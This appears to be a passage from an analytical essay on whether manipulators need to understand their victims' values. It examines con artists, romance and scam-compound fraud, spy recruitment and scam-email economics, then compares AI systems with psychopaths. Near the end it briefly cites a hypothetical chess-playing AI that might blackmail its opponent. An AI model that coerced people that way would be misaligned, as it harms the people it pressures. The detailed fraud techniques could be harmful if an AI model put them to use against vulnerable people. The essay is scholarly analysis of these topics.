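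Tracking behaviour is enough for level 1, but it fails when the setting changes. Suppose two partners each pay in 80 every round, one to encourage the other players and the second because she would be ashamed to hold back. Then the experimenter announces that the next round is the last. The first partner keeps her money, since there are no later rounds for her example to influence, while the second pays in 80 as usual. A player who knew what each partner valued could have predicted this, but one who had only recorded their payments would have to wait for the last round to find out.

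### Choosing victims by their walk

A more sinister talent would be spotting a vulnerable person at a glance. Wheeler, Book and Costello (2009), in *Psychopathic Traits and Perceptions of Victim Vulnerability*, showed 47 male students at a Canadian university 12 short videos of people walking down a hallway. Half of the walkers had said they had been victims of something at least as bad as bullying. The students imagined they were muggers and rated how good a victim each walker would make. Those with more psychopathic traits were better at telling the past victims from the others (a correlation of .38).

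*Psychopathy and Victim Selection* (Book, Costello and Camilleri, 2013) repeated the experiment with violent offenders in a maximum-security prison, and the more psychopathic men were again more accurate. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke of the student sample. But the prisoners watched the same 12 videos, so the two studies together cover only 12 walkers.

Another team later filmed 32 new people and showed each of 247 criminology students 16 of the videos. Overall, psychopathic traits had no relationship with accuracy (−.06). The researchers found positive correlations for White men judging White men (.25) and for Black men judging Black men (.64), and suggested that the skill is limited to men judging other men of their own race. But only ten Black men took part in the second comparison, and the researchers divided the students and videos in so many ways that a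 few significant results could easily have appeared by chance. More psychopathic students were slightly worse at judging Black men. The students' own history of violence made no difference to their accuracy, so practice doesn't seem to help either.

In all three experiments, "accurate" meant correctly guessing who had been a victim in the past. Having been a victim isn't quite the same as being vulnerable, since some people are robbed because of where they live, and being attacked may change how someone walks. Even a perfect score would only show that someone knows whom they could rob, which doesn't require knowing what victims care about beyond their wish not to get hurt.

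### Expecting the worst of people

Black and colleagues found that people with strong dark-triad traits tend to see others as weak or bad. This bias could be mistaken for insight. A man who thinks everyone is an easy target will be right about every real victim he meets, and may forget the people he failed to fool. The bias wouldn't have helped in the walking experiments, because half of the videos showed people who had not been victims. Outside the laboratory, a fraudster who contacts hundreds of strangers can be wrong about most of them and still profit.

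Machiavellianism questionnaires also measure whether someone has a low opinion of people, but that opinion isn't always accurate. In Czibor's public goods game, a student who expected everybody to free-ride would have been wrong about roughly three in four players. Even in a second version, where only the richest player in each group won any money, 24 of the 150 students kept paying generously into the pot.

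Machiavellians may not always act on their cynicism. In the trust game, they handed over as much money as other participants, with no guarantee of getting any back. They may say people can't be trusted and still have a fairly realistic idea of what a stranger will do with a small sum of money.

A manipulator who does believe the worst of everyone may succeed for a long time before the mistake causes him trouble. Suppose the con man assumes that Ruth is paying for Daniel's training so that he will have to look after her when she is old. His pitch about course fees will still work. But he might then hint that her profits come at the expense of less careful investors, expecting this to please her by making her feel clever, and she would ask for her money back instead.

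### Dark empaths

Averages could hide a minority who combine dark traits with real insight. In 2021, Heym and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. One group, which they called "dark empaths", had both dark traits and high empathy. According to Shukla and Upadhyay, dark empaths were less aggressive and had better well-being than people with dark traits and little empathy.

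*Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* describes cognitive empathy as a neutral capacity that people can use to help or to exploit others. Dark empaths sound well suited to manipulation, but their affective empathy was also high, so they aren't a clear example of understanding without feeling. If they really do share other people's distress, that may be why they are less aggressive. The grouping also doesn't measure how accurately they read people, and narcissists' high opinion of their own insight is a good reason to test it.

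None of these experiments asked participants to work out what a particular person values. Researchers could test this by recruiting pairs of friends, asking each to rank what matters most to them, and having the other guess the ranking. They would need to score separately how well participants know what people generally value and how well they know the ways their friend differs from most people. A cynical con man should do badly on the first score but might do well on the second. He might underestimate how honest Ruth and her neighbour are, but still see that Ruth cares more about independence.

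## What do skilled con artists know about their victims?

The students and prisoners in these experiments may have had manipulative personalities, but most of them probably weren't especially skilled at manipulation. Professional con artists need some skill, because their income depends on persuading people to hand over money or property. Nobody has assessed most of them for psychopathy, so we can't learn from their careers what uncaring people in particular can understand. But we can go through a successful fraud and ask what the con artist had to know about the victim at each step. This tests premise 2, the claim that exploiting people successfully requires knowing what they value.

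### Ten stages of a long con

The classic account of such a fraud is *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940). Maurer, a linguist, recorded the slang of American confidence men and had to describe their swindles to explain what the words meant.

A short con takes only what the mark is carrying, while a big con sends him home for more money. A roper finds the mark, often on a train or a ship, makes friends with him and introduces him to the inside man, who runs the swindle. They take him to a "big store", a fake betting shop or broker's office where all the other customers work for the gang. In one version, called the wire, the inside man pretends that he can get racing results shortly before the bookmaker does. The mark wins a few bets, brings his savings and loses everything through an apparent mistake.

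Maurer divides the big con into ten stages. He doesn't list what the operators need to know at each one, but his descriptions suggest something like this:

| Stage | What the operators need to know about the mark | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a well-off victim | Whether he has money | 1 |
| 2. Gain his confidence | What kind of company he likes and trusts | 2 |
| 3. Introduce him to the inside man | Whose success would impress him | 2 |
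| 4. Show him a dishonest way to make money | Whether he will cheat, and what excuse he needs | 2 |
| 5. Let him win | Almost nothing, since winning encourages most people | 1 |
| 6. Work out how much he will invest | What he owns, and what he would risk | 1, possibly 3 |
| 7. Send him home for the money | Whether he will keep quiet and come back | 1 or 2 |
| 8. Take the money | Almost nothing | None |
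| 9. Get rid of him quietly | What frightens or consoles him | 2, possibly 3 |
| 10. Prevent legal action | Almost nothing, if they have bribed the police | None |

The roper's main skill was listening. He looked for a prosperous man who seemed lonely and eager to chat, and judged from casual conversation whether the man was ready to be cheated, according to *Homo Sapiens*, a Law & Liberty essay on Maurer. But being lonely in a strange town has more to do with a man's circumstances than his values. Almost anyone can become a victim at the wrong moment, according to a discussion of Konnikova's book *The Confidence Game* on the website Farnam Street. If circumstances matter that much, a roper can do well by noticing who is far from home, without learning much about what they want.

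The fight store, a forerunner of the big con, shows how a gang could cheat a mark without knowing him well. The roper posed as the disgruntled secretary of a millionaire who liked to bet on boxing. He told the mark that the millionaire's boxer had agreed to lose the next fight, and that he needed someone dependable to bet against the boxer. The gang often let the mark hold the satchel with everybody's stakes to show their high opinion of him, but secretly swapped it for one full of paper in case he ran off. They knew he would like being treated as trustworthy, as most people do, and the swap meant they didn't need to know whether he was.

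Level 3 would be useful at the sixth stage. Maurer's marks sold property, borrowed from friends and embezzled from their employers. If a gang knew which of these a man would refuse to do, it would know something about how he ranked his values. But the gang could also just encourage him and see how much money he brought, because a man who believes he can't lose will search his own assets more thoroughly than a stranger could.

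The inside man probably needs the most insight. *The American Confidence Man*, biblio-excerptise's notes on the 1974 version of Maurer's book, includes Maurer's view that an inside man must be able to improvise and must know enough psychology to control the mark for days or weeks. The gang can't rehearse for everything, since a mark may suddenly want to consult his banker or feel sorry for the bookmaker. An inside man who knew what the mark cared about would have a better chance of responding well.

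Plenty of frauds work on honest people such as Ruth, so con men were wrong to believe that "you can't cheat an honest man," a maxim Maurer calls trite but sage. The maxim does fit the wire, because an honest man would refuse to bet on a race that had already finished. But this only shows that the wire selected dishonest victims.

Most of what Maurer reports about con men's insight came from con men. He changed some names and circumstances to protect them, and asked in his will for his archive to be destroyed, so nobody can check his notes. Luc Sante, who introduced a later edition, mentions the "casual hyperbole" of the trade. Con men who describe the same ten stages are probably right about the procedure, but they had good reason to exaggerate how well they understood their marks, and no victims were there to contradict them.

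### Keeping the mark quiet

A con man normally loses interest in a victim, or mark, once he has the money, but a furious victim may go to the police. *On Cooling the Mark Out* (Goffman, 1952) describes how one member of the gang, the cooler, may stay behind to calm the victim and persuade him to accept the loss.

The sociologist Goffman thought that the size of the loss didn't fully explain the victim's anger. In his view, many victims believe they are shrewd and join the scheme partly to prove it. Before that, such a man could explain his modest success by saying that he had never had a fair chance, or wasn't really interested in money. As he becomes sure that he can't lose, he gives up these excuses and commits himself to the view that he is shrewd. When he loses, the only explanation left is that he is a fool. Online investment scammers make a related appeal. Asyalı and colleagues found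 that they play on their victims' need for self-growth.

The cooler therefore has to repair the man's opinion of himself. He may let the man shout, or stall him with the hope that the money isn't quite gone, while he gets used to the loss. He also has to offer a way of looking at the loss that the man can live with. If the cooler works out what the man was trying to prove, he has reached level 3, because he knows something the man values for its own sake and can predict how the man will react to an unfamiliar humiliation. Hearing that bankers have made the same mistake might console the man, but it would hardly help Ruth, who never thought of herself as a financial genius. She would be dreading the day she had to ask her daughter for money.

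Gangs also had cruder methods. At the end of a fight-store swindle, one boxer appeared to drop dead with blood spurting from his mouth, and everybody fled to avoid arrest for manslaughter. adiamond.me's *The Big Con* (2023) describes a later trick with chicken blood that left the mark too frightened of a murder charge to worry about his savings. Such a scare would work on both shrewd and modest men.

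Goffman's essay isn't independent support for Maurer's picture, because he took most of his criminal terms from Maurer and his real subject is how people cope with ordinary failures, such as losing a job. Con men and police officials both told Maurer that about nine in ten victims never complained, but this doesn't show that coolers understood them. To complain, many victims would have had to admit to attempted fraud, and some never knew they had been cheated. Skeptic retells Maurer's story of a victim who spotted his deceivers in the street several years later and ran towards them. Their hearts sank, but the magazine uses the story to show that victims can fall for the same con again, so the con men had apparently misread him even though they had known him well enough to rob him.

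Goffman also gives a reason to think that con men may care about their victims. He writes that a con man avoids remorse by deciding that the mark is a fool and not quite a full person, greedy for illegal profits but not decent enough to admit it. A man who felt nothing wouldn't need this excuse. Goffman thinks that coolers of all kinds, including those in ordinary businesses, find it hard not to feel guilty when they see someone suffering in front of them. If he is right, the con men who best understand what a loss means to the victim may be those with some sympathy to suppress, which would make them poor evidence for premise 1, since it requires manipulators who care little. But Goffman offers no interviews with coolers to support this.

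### An ideal partner

Romance fraud seems to require much more knowledge of the victim, since the offender pretends to be the love of her life. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims, typically for three to five hours each. Sixteen of them had lost money. She divides the fraud into seven stages. The victim hopes to find an ideal partner, then comes across a profile that seems to fit. The offender grooms her, sometimes for months, before he asks for money, and then he keeps asking. In a few cases he goes on to sexual abuse over a webcam. Many victims are later deceived again, by the same offender or a new one.

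Romance scammers start with a generic ideal partner. Whitty (2015), in *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, combined the interviews with 200 posts from a support forum and the experience of a British police expert. The profiles were fairly basic. Men typically saw a beautiful woman of thirty or younger with little money, and women saw an attractive professional or army officer, often a widower with a child. Offenders also sent love poems, often copied. The profiles and poems require only a rough idea of what men and women tend to look for.

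The victims then supplied the details. They told the offender things they had never told anyone, and often realised afterwards that he had disclosed much less. A woman Whitty calls Pam remembered her offender asking about her first childhood nightmares and what she liked to eat. He promised to cook for her, which no boyfriend had done except at a barbecue. Another offender asked Fiona what she wanted to do with her life, and she said she wanted to live in France. He asked how much money she had, then offered to marry her, put in the same amount and go there with her. After about a month of this, he pleaded for help, and she paid more than £90,000 in a weekend.

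Fiona had told him about something that may have mattered to her for its own sake (level 3), and he used it as a pitch (level 2). He didn't need to know whether France meant sunshine, a fresh start or getting away from her relatives, because she could fill that in herself. Whitty explains such relationships partly with Joseph Walther's theory that people who communicate online tend to idealise each other, since senders choose what to reveal and readers imagine the rest. A victim who feels that the offender understood her better than anyone may have imagined some of that understanding herself.

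Offenders also misread people. One broke up with Pam over money, and she soon made up with him and paid. When a man called Mark asked too many questions, another offender accused him of not caring, and Mark left. A good judge of character might have predicted that the two would react differently. The way offenders responded to failed requests looks more like trial and error than insight. Some returned to grooming, and others asked for less, in one case coming down from $2,000 to $300.

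The best sign of deeper knowledge is what offenders do after the victim discovers the fraud. Some victims grieved more for the relationship than for the money, even though they had mortgaged their houses. Some offenders wrote to confess everything but added that they really had fallen in love, which suits a victim who values the relationship most. Others posed as African police officers who could recover the money for a fee. If offenders chose the story to match the victim, they were using level 3 knowledge. They may equally have chosen it without considering the victim, and the victims can't tell us which because they saw only the messages.

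### Trust within a community

An offender can skip much of this work by exploiting trust that already exists. In affinity fraud, he targets a church, an immigrant community or another close group that he belongs to or pretends to belong to. According to an *Investor Alert* from the SEC, the US financial regulator, offenders commonly enlist a respected leader, who may recommend the investment without knowing it is a fraud. Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the promoter pays earlier investors with money from new ones. Members who have been paid can then sincerely tell their friends how well they are doing.

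Some con artists really belong to the group they defraud. The promoter of a $7.5 million scheme among Persian Jews in Los Angeles was a member of that community. Someone who has lived in a community for years may reach level 4 for the values its members share, but he learns most of this by taking part in ordinary life, before he has any plan to rob them, rather than by working people out in order to exploit them.

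The fraud doesn't seem to need such knowledge. Another scheme on the SEC's list mainly targeted Dominican and Brazilian immigrants, but also drew in Chinese, Vietnamese and Haitian communities. Its promoters probably didn't understand all five communities as their members do. They only needed to know that people tend to trust a recommendation from one of their own, which is level 2 knowledge and true almost everywhere. The pastor who recommends the investment may know the victims best, and he may care about them a great deal.

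The SEC also warns that victims often try to settle matters within the group instead of going to the authorities. A promoter who counted on this because he knew they valued peace in the community above their legal rights would be using level 3 knowledge. But their habit of settling things privately would protect him just as well if he had never thought about it.

### Why people spy

Intelligence agencies write down their theories of what motivates people and teach them to new officers. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, explains that CIA officers have long learned four reasons for spying: money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego, known together as MICE. Burkett thinks the list leads officers to misread their agents, the people they recruit to supply secrets.

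An officer who decides that his agent works for money can misjudge him, even though money looks like the most important of the four. In a study of Americans caught spying, the share who gave money as their reason rose from 47% in the early decades of the Cold War to 74% in the 1980s. But an officer who settles on this motive will expect to control his agent by withholding money. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a former officer, who repeatedly saw Americans do this and thought it often led to unreliable information. Burkett adds that a committed agent may start to feel like hired help. This is a failure at level 3, because the officer knew what the agent would accept but not what the agent valued, and found out only when circumstances changed.

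Burkett's alternative to MICE is RASCLS, drawn from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. An officer might do someone a small favour to make them feel obliged, or obtain a minor agreement that makes a larger one seem consistent. Burkett finds RASCLS more nuanced than MICE, but he also describes people's responses to the six principles as universal. An officer could apply them all without learning what a particular agent wanted, whereas MICE, though crude, at least makes him ask why that person would take the risk.

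The examples in the article show more about a person's motives than either list does. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer, sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in the 1950s, apparently to support both a wife and a mistress. But his case officer also reminded him of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime, and encouraged his belief that the state had betrayed the peasants. Burkett sorts these facts under liking, authority and consistency. The details about the brother and the peasants would be more useful than those labels for predicting what Popov would risk his life for.

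A case officer has more reason than most fraudsters to reach level 3, because the relationship may last for years and the agent has to make dangerous decisions alone. Burkett says the agent should come to believe, "hopefully with good reason", that the officer truly understands him. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* gives an example from Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer. One of his agents, in a country that didn't allow religion, admitted he was deeply religious, and the two talked about faith and prayed together. O'Shea may have understood this value at level 4. But if he prayed sincerely, he shared it, so his success doesn't show that someone could understand it without caring about it.

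Some famous recruitments also look more skilful afterwards than they did at the time. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames went to the Soviet embassy in Washington intending to sell some information once, for $50,000. The KGB's Victor Cherkashin assured him that his safety was their only concern, and asked whom they needed to protect him from. Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. Cherkashin's appeal to Ames's fear worked, but he had not foreseen how much Ames would reveal. The account comes from Cherkashin's own memoir, in which he admits that the list shocked him.

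### The failures nobody writes down

Con artists' memoirs seldom describe failed approaches, so popular books that draw on them have the same gap. Konnikova's book, for instance, drew on autobiographies, news reports and interviews, according to a review in Scientific American. Without a record of failures, it is hard to tell whether a con artist's successes came from insight or luck.

Suppose that two ropers each meet 400 travellers, 20 of whom would fall for the wire. The first judges people poorly, so he tries his story on 200 at random and catches about 10. The second judges them well and also catches 10, but approaches only 40. A writer who interviewed the victims would hear much the same from both groups, perhaps that the roper seemed to know exactly what they wanted. The two men differ only in their refusals, about 190 for the first and 30 for the second, which nobody has recorded.

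A long con takes days of work, and 190 failed approaches would waste a lot of time, so Maurer's ropers probably had some of the second man's judgement. An online scammer, who can send messages at almost no cost, needs it less. Skeptic argues that the best cons never come to light. If so, the most perceptive con artists may be missing from the evidence, though nobody can say how many there are or what they know.

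One gang's mistake about its victim is well documented because he wrote a memoir. In 1919 James Norfleet, a Texas rancher, met con men posing as friendly businessmen in Dallas. Gizmodo's *How to Spot a Sucker From 50 Paces* describes him as deep in the con within twenty-four hours, playing his part in a tightly scripted nine-act drama. He lost $20,000 and then another $25,000 to the same gang, because he hadn't realised that the first loss was a swindle. In the last act, as Amy Reading explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim turns the tables on con men*, he was supposed to go home and keep quiet out of shame and fear of prosecution, but he went after the gang instead.

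The gang knew how to get Norfleet's money twice, but not what he would do when he found out. They may not have needed to know. If nine victims in ten never go to the police, a gang can assume that no victim will and accept an occasional exception like Norfleet.

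## How much manipulation works without understanding the victim?

A gang could succeed with little insight into individual victims if it can withstand an occasional one like J. Frank Norfleet, who hunted down the men who swindled him. Its victims might feel deeply understood even if it told them all the same thing.

### One sketch for everybody

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the psychologist Forer (1949) recalls meeting a nightclub handwriting reader who thought his method must be scientific because his clients agreed with the results. Forer suspected he could get the same agreement without looking at any handwriting, and tried it on his introductory psychology class.

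The 39 students took a personality test, and a week later each received a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were otherwise identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. One statement was that the reader tended to be self-critical, and another was that the reader had a great deal of unused capacity. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, and five gave it less than 4. On average, they marked about ten of the statements as true.

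The students also approved of the test that had supposedly produced the sketch. One student accepted only five statements but still gave the test 4 out of 5. Across the class, ratings of the test were not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted.

Forer argued that everyone has nearly every psychological trait to some degree, and that people differ in how strong each trait is and how much it matters compared with the others. The sketch described security as one of the reader's major goals, and 28 students agreed. Ruth would probably agree too, but that wouldn't show whether she would give up security to stay independent.

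Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the students to recall their ratings. Of the 16 present who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered giving it a lower rating, and nobody remembered giving it a higher one. Fraud victims may likewise remember being more suspicious than they were.

### Who supplies the insight?

Cold reading is the art of persuading a stranger that you know all about their character and problems. According to Hyman's *Cold Reading* (1977), a lazy reader memorises a speech that fits almost anyone, while a skilled one starts with general remarks, watches how the client reacts and follows up whatever seems to matter.

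Either way, the client supplies much of what the reader seems to know. Hyman's most important advice to readers is to tell the client at the start that she must help interpret the reading. Suppose a reader tells Ruth that somebody young in her family has reached a crossroads. She thinks of Daniel and mentions his training. Ten minutes later, the reader tells Ruth she is worried about whether the boy will qualify, and she wonders how he could know. Hyman once watched a client talk for three quarters of a tea-leaf reading. Afterwards she insisted she hadn't said a word, and praised the reader for telling her things she had said herself.

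People who give readings can also fool themselves. Hyman read palms as a teenager and came to believe in palmistry because his clients were so satisfied. Then, at a professional mentalist's suggestion, he told clients the opposite of what their lines indicated, and they were just as satisfied. A con man who boasts to a writer about his insight may also sincerely believe in it and be wrong.

Hyman describes several experiments showing that people can feel understood when they aren't. In one, two experienced psychologists wrote a sketch of each of 44 students from the results of a standard personality test. Each student then chose between that sketch and a fake one, and 26 chose the fake. This isn't reliably more than half, but most students should have preferred the real sketches if these had captured something distinctive. In another experiment, people asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions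 about a serious personal problem. The answers came from a table of random numbers, yet the typical participant was sure that the counsellor understood.

Asking for information also helps. Students rated a supposed astrological sketch about 3.2 out of 5 if they were told it was true of people in general, 3.76 if they had first supplied their month and year of birth, and higher still if they had also supplied the day. Similarly, a romance scammer may seem to understand a woman partly because he asked about her childhood.

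Hyman doesn't think skilled readers are ignorant, though. He retells a magician's story about a young woman who visited a reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader concluded that her husband had recently died and left her poor, that she now had a job on her feet, and that she had come about love or money, as most of his female clients did. He guessed that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about marrying so soon, and told her to go ahead.

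If the story is true, he worked out a lot in a few minutes. But he only had to find out which answer she wanted (level 2), not whether she would still be glad of it in a year. Clients of fortune-tellers also risk very little by agreeing, since it is easier to accept a flattering description of yourself than to hand over your savings to the person who gave it.

### Letting the wrong people drop out

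A scammer who writes to strangers doesn't have to convince most of them. Emails that offer a share of a stolen African fortune strike most people as comical. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why the senders don't invent a more believable story. In 51% of such emails in one online collection, the money supposedly came from Nigeria, and in another 34% it came from elsewhere in West Africa, even though many people associated Nigeria with scams.

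Herley's explanation is that the scammer wants replies only from people who will eventually pay. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long correspondence, which wastes his time if the person sees through the scam after two weeks. He can't tell who is gullible, but an absurd email puts off nearly everyone else.

The argument can be made exact. Let *d* be the share of recipients who would pay if he pursued them, whom Herley calls viable. Let *G* be the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. The scammer pursues a share *t* of the viable people (the true positive rate) and a share *f* of everyone else (the false positive rate). If he writes to *N* people, his expected profit is

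*N* × [*d* · *t* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *f* · *C*].

The first term is what he gains from the victims, and the second is what he wastes on the others. The total is positive only if

*f*/*t* < [*d*/(1 − *d*)] · (*G*/*C*).

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is viable, a victim is worth $2,000 and a wasted correspondence costs $20. The right-hand side is then 1/9,999 × 100, or about 1%. Even if the scammer pursues every viable person, he loses money if he also pursues more than about 1% of the rest.

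Now suppose he writes to a million people, 100 of whom are viable, and pursues everyone who replies. These invented figures compare two emails:

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 80 | 40 |
| Others who reply | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| *f*/*t* | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Gain from victims | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of the others | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Result | $240,000 loss | $60,000 profit |

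The absurd email brings in half as many victims but is the only one that makes money. Recipients sort themselves by whether they reply, so the scammer gets victims as well chosen as a roper's without having to judge anyone.

Herley derived this from a model and didn't compare the profits from real emails, so the senders may just be copying one another. Copying would be little evidence that they understand their victims. Herley thinks scammers are more likely to find a profitable strategy by trial and error than by analysis. But he also says the scam takes skill in manipulation, and someone still has to keep the correspondence going until the victim pays.

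The formula also shows when knowing the victim is worth the effort. If a wasted correspondence cost 20 cents instead of $20, the limit would rise to about 100%, and the scammer could just about afford to pursue everyone. If it cost $200, the limit would fall to 0.1%, and he would need a much better way of telling people apart.

### Scripts and the people who follow them

Romance and investment frauds take weeks of conversation, so filtering for likely victims isn't enough. Gangs therefore write much of the conversation in advance. The UN human rights office's briefing paper *Online Scam Operations and Trafficking into Forced Criminality in Southeast Asia* (2023) reports that some operations have detailed manuals and scripts and make trafficked workers follow them.

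The US Department of Justice describes something similar in *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025), its indictment of the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate. Prosecutors allege that his company ran at least ten forced-labour compounds, and that he kept a ledger showing which building and floor handled which fraud. Two facilities allegedly used 1,250 phones to control 76,000 social media accounts. Company documents explained how to build rapport with victims and recommended profile photos of women who were not "too beautiful", so that the accounts would look genuine.

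Gangs also divide the work so that no single worker needs to know much. *Trafficking into Cyber Scam Operations* (2026), an assessment by the OSCE, a European security organisation, describes call centres that police found in North Macedonia in 2021. The gang had brought workers from Taiwan to defraud people in China and Taiwan, and divided the workers into three levels. The first posed as clerks at a bank, post office or insurance company. The second posed as police officers and demanded proof that the victim had paid a fictitious penalty. The third posed as prosecutors and judges, and threatened serious charges unless the victim transferred money. Each caller needed to play one role convincingly, and the fraud relied on a fear of prosecution that most people share.

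In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds, most of them low-level scammers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built their trust. One former worker said they had to learn a target's job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Another said they just copied and pasted scripted dialogue, though they were also trained in how to give targets "emotional value" and in a popular system of personality types.

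A scam worker can send a lonely man the right message on the ninth day because the script calls for it, just as a cook can follow a bread recipe without knowing why the dough has to rest. The knowledge that makes the message effective is in the script, and the worker may have none of it.

The scripts no longer seem to be enough once the victim has to hand over a lot of money. According to Gressel and colleagues, the insiders consistently said that senior specialists take over then because the work requires improvisation, attention to emotional cues and quick answers to resistance. So some kind of insight still seems to matter. But the specialist is new to the relationship and replaces someone who has talked to the victim every day for a month, which would be odd if success depended on a deep understanding of this particular person. The gang may have other reasons for the switch, such as not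 trusting a captive worker with large payments, and the specialist can read the old messages. Still, the practice suggests that general skill at closing a deal matters more to the gang than long acquaintance with the victim.

### Did the author of the script understand people?

Someone has to write the recipe that a scammer follows. One survivor of a scam compound in Myanmar played a successful woman in the beauty industry. The job made her look too well off to be after a man's money, and most men wouldn't ask about the details. Whoever invented the character had anticipated two ways men become suspicious. This is level 2 knowledge, about men in general. The author could have acquired it by thinking about men, or by losing several targets who asked too many questions about an earlier character's job.

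Trial and error can make manipulation much more effective. Suppose a gang tries one opening on 5,000 widows and gets 15 payments, then tries another, about grandchildren, on 5,000 more and gets 40. It keeps the second and starts testing the next line. After a year, the script might be very effective even if nobody in the gang could say whether it works through love, guilt or fear of being forgotten. Gressel and colleagues report that senior staff refine the scripts, but they don't report how the staff decide what to change.

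This method needs a lot of victims. Herley points out that a scammer must find many victims to learn how to recognise them, but can't find many until he has learned. A compound with hundreds of workers is in a much better position than a scammer working alone.

It also needs openings to test, and a writer who knows that people want love and security will think of better ones than a writer who tries sentences at random. He probably knows this already, because he wants them himself. So some understanding of common values (level 3) is likely to get into the script, but he may have picked it up in ordinary life or copied it from another gang's manual.

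Workers following a script improved only by trial and error would still offer to pay for Daniel's course after he had decided to go fishing. The gang could add a line about boats after the script failed with a few grandmothers, and this is a good enough way to learn when it has thousands of targets.

### Somebody, or Ruth in particular

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that all of these examples involve easy victims. Forer fooled nearly a whole class, but only for a few minutes, and the students lost nothing by believing him. The absurd email works on only a tiny minority. Scam compounds do keep people engaged for months, but they drop those who answer rarely or keep raising doubts, so their profits are weak evidence that the same script could win over someone who resists.

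If a crude pitch works on 1% of people, a scammer who tries it on 300 strangers has about a 95% chance of at least one success. But suppose a property developer needs Ruth's house because it stands in the middle of his site. He can't move on to someone else if she refuses, and making the pitch to her 300 times won't give him the same odds, because she will remember each attempt and trust him less.

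He offers more than the house is worth, and she refuses. Then he offers her a free flat for life in a building he owns. He thinks this is generous, but it reminds Ruth of her uncle paying her father's debts. Someone who understood what independence means to her (level 4) would have offered her another house, in her own name, with no further dealings between them. He might also have found that offer by trial and error, but he has only a few attempts before she stops opening the door.

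Manipulating someone for years is harder still, because their circumstances change. The intelligence officers who assumed their agents were motivated only by money were unprepared for such changes.

So premise 2 looks false if "exploiting people" means exploiting whoever is easy to exploit, and much more plausible if it means steering a chosen person. Even then, coercion is an important exception. According to OHCHR, the compounds' operators confiscate workers' passports, load them with growing debts and beat those who miss their targets. They control particular people for long periods, against determined resistance, and need to know little more about them than that they fear pain and want to go home. The developer can't coerce Ruth like this. He needs her to agree, so knowing why she keeps saying no would help him a great deal.

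## Does the comparison with psychopaths hold for AI?

If the property developer used an AI system to negotiate with Ruth, it would have to work out why she keeps saying no, and it would presumably feel nothing for her. Journalists like to call such systems psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025) collects some of the headlines in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* and argues that AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but can still find effective means to their ends. She borrows an example from an AI textbook, in which a system whose only goal is to win at chess might blackmail its opponent.

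Nerantzi has in mind a psychopath who is callous and manipulative but plans ahead, holds down a job and stays out of prison. This is a sensible choice, because a chess program has little in common with an impulsive man who has a long criminal record. But the PCL-R can miss psychopaths of this kind.

She makes the comparison mainly to examine responsibility. Most writers on the subject think an AI system can't be morally responsible for harm, partly because it can't feel what harm is. That reason seems to excuse psychopaths too, if they really lack the relevant emotions. Someone who blames psychopaths because they can reason about their actions has to explain why an AI system that reasons equally well isn't also to blame. The comparison is useful for testing whether views about responsibility are consistent, however different psychopaths and AI systems are in other ways.

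The comparison is less reliable as a guide to what psychopaths or AI systems know. Nerantzi describes psychopaths' cognitive empathy as intact, but Song and colleagues' pooled results show a small deficit. Nerantzi also says psychopaths see every offence as merely a breach of convention, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake Blair's subjects made.

Others use the comparison as a warning. Developers often train chatbots to predict people's emotions and respond sympathetically. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable, 2026) likens this to how human sociopaths learn suitable reactions without feeling anything. (Writers on AI mostly use "sociopath" and "psychopath" interchangeably.) According to Futurism, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that AI without consciousness will be sociopathic, and proposes testing whether a computer can tell a human from another computer.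 But human psychopaths are conscious, so consciousness isn't enough to make a mind care. A con man would also pass Graziano's test, since he knows that Ruth is a person.

### A proof and a forecast

The comparison can support the claim that a mind can understand what people value without caring about it, and the separate claim that AI systems will turn out that way.

One well-documented psychopath would be enough to prove that a mind can understand values without concern for others, but the human evidence falls somewhat short of this. Many callous people know which appeals move their victims (level 2), and some seem to know more, but nobody has shown that a person without concern for others reached level 4. Even a clear case wouldn't show that a mind without concerns of any kind can understand values, because a man who understood Ruth's dread of dependence and didn't care about her would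 probably still care about his own independence.

Artificial agents provide more direct evidence, though only about very simple knowledge. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated agents that learned to keep their own internal state in balance, much as an animal keeps itself fed. Some agents could observe their partner's internal state, while for others the partner's state directly affected their own. In three simple environments, agents helped their partners only when the partner's distress could affect their own well-being, not when they could merely observe it.

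This result nearly follows from the setup, because an agent that learns only to look after itself has no reason to help unless helping benefits it. It still shows that having information about others doesn't by itself make an agent care about them. But reading a partner's internal state falls far short of knowing what a person values.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who has worked with Man, wants to use this kind of link to make AI safer. Crable quotes his view that an empathic AI must plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. The link alone wouldn't guarantee good treatment, because a system disturbed by Ruth's distress could restore its balance by helping her, sedating her or no longer monitoring her.

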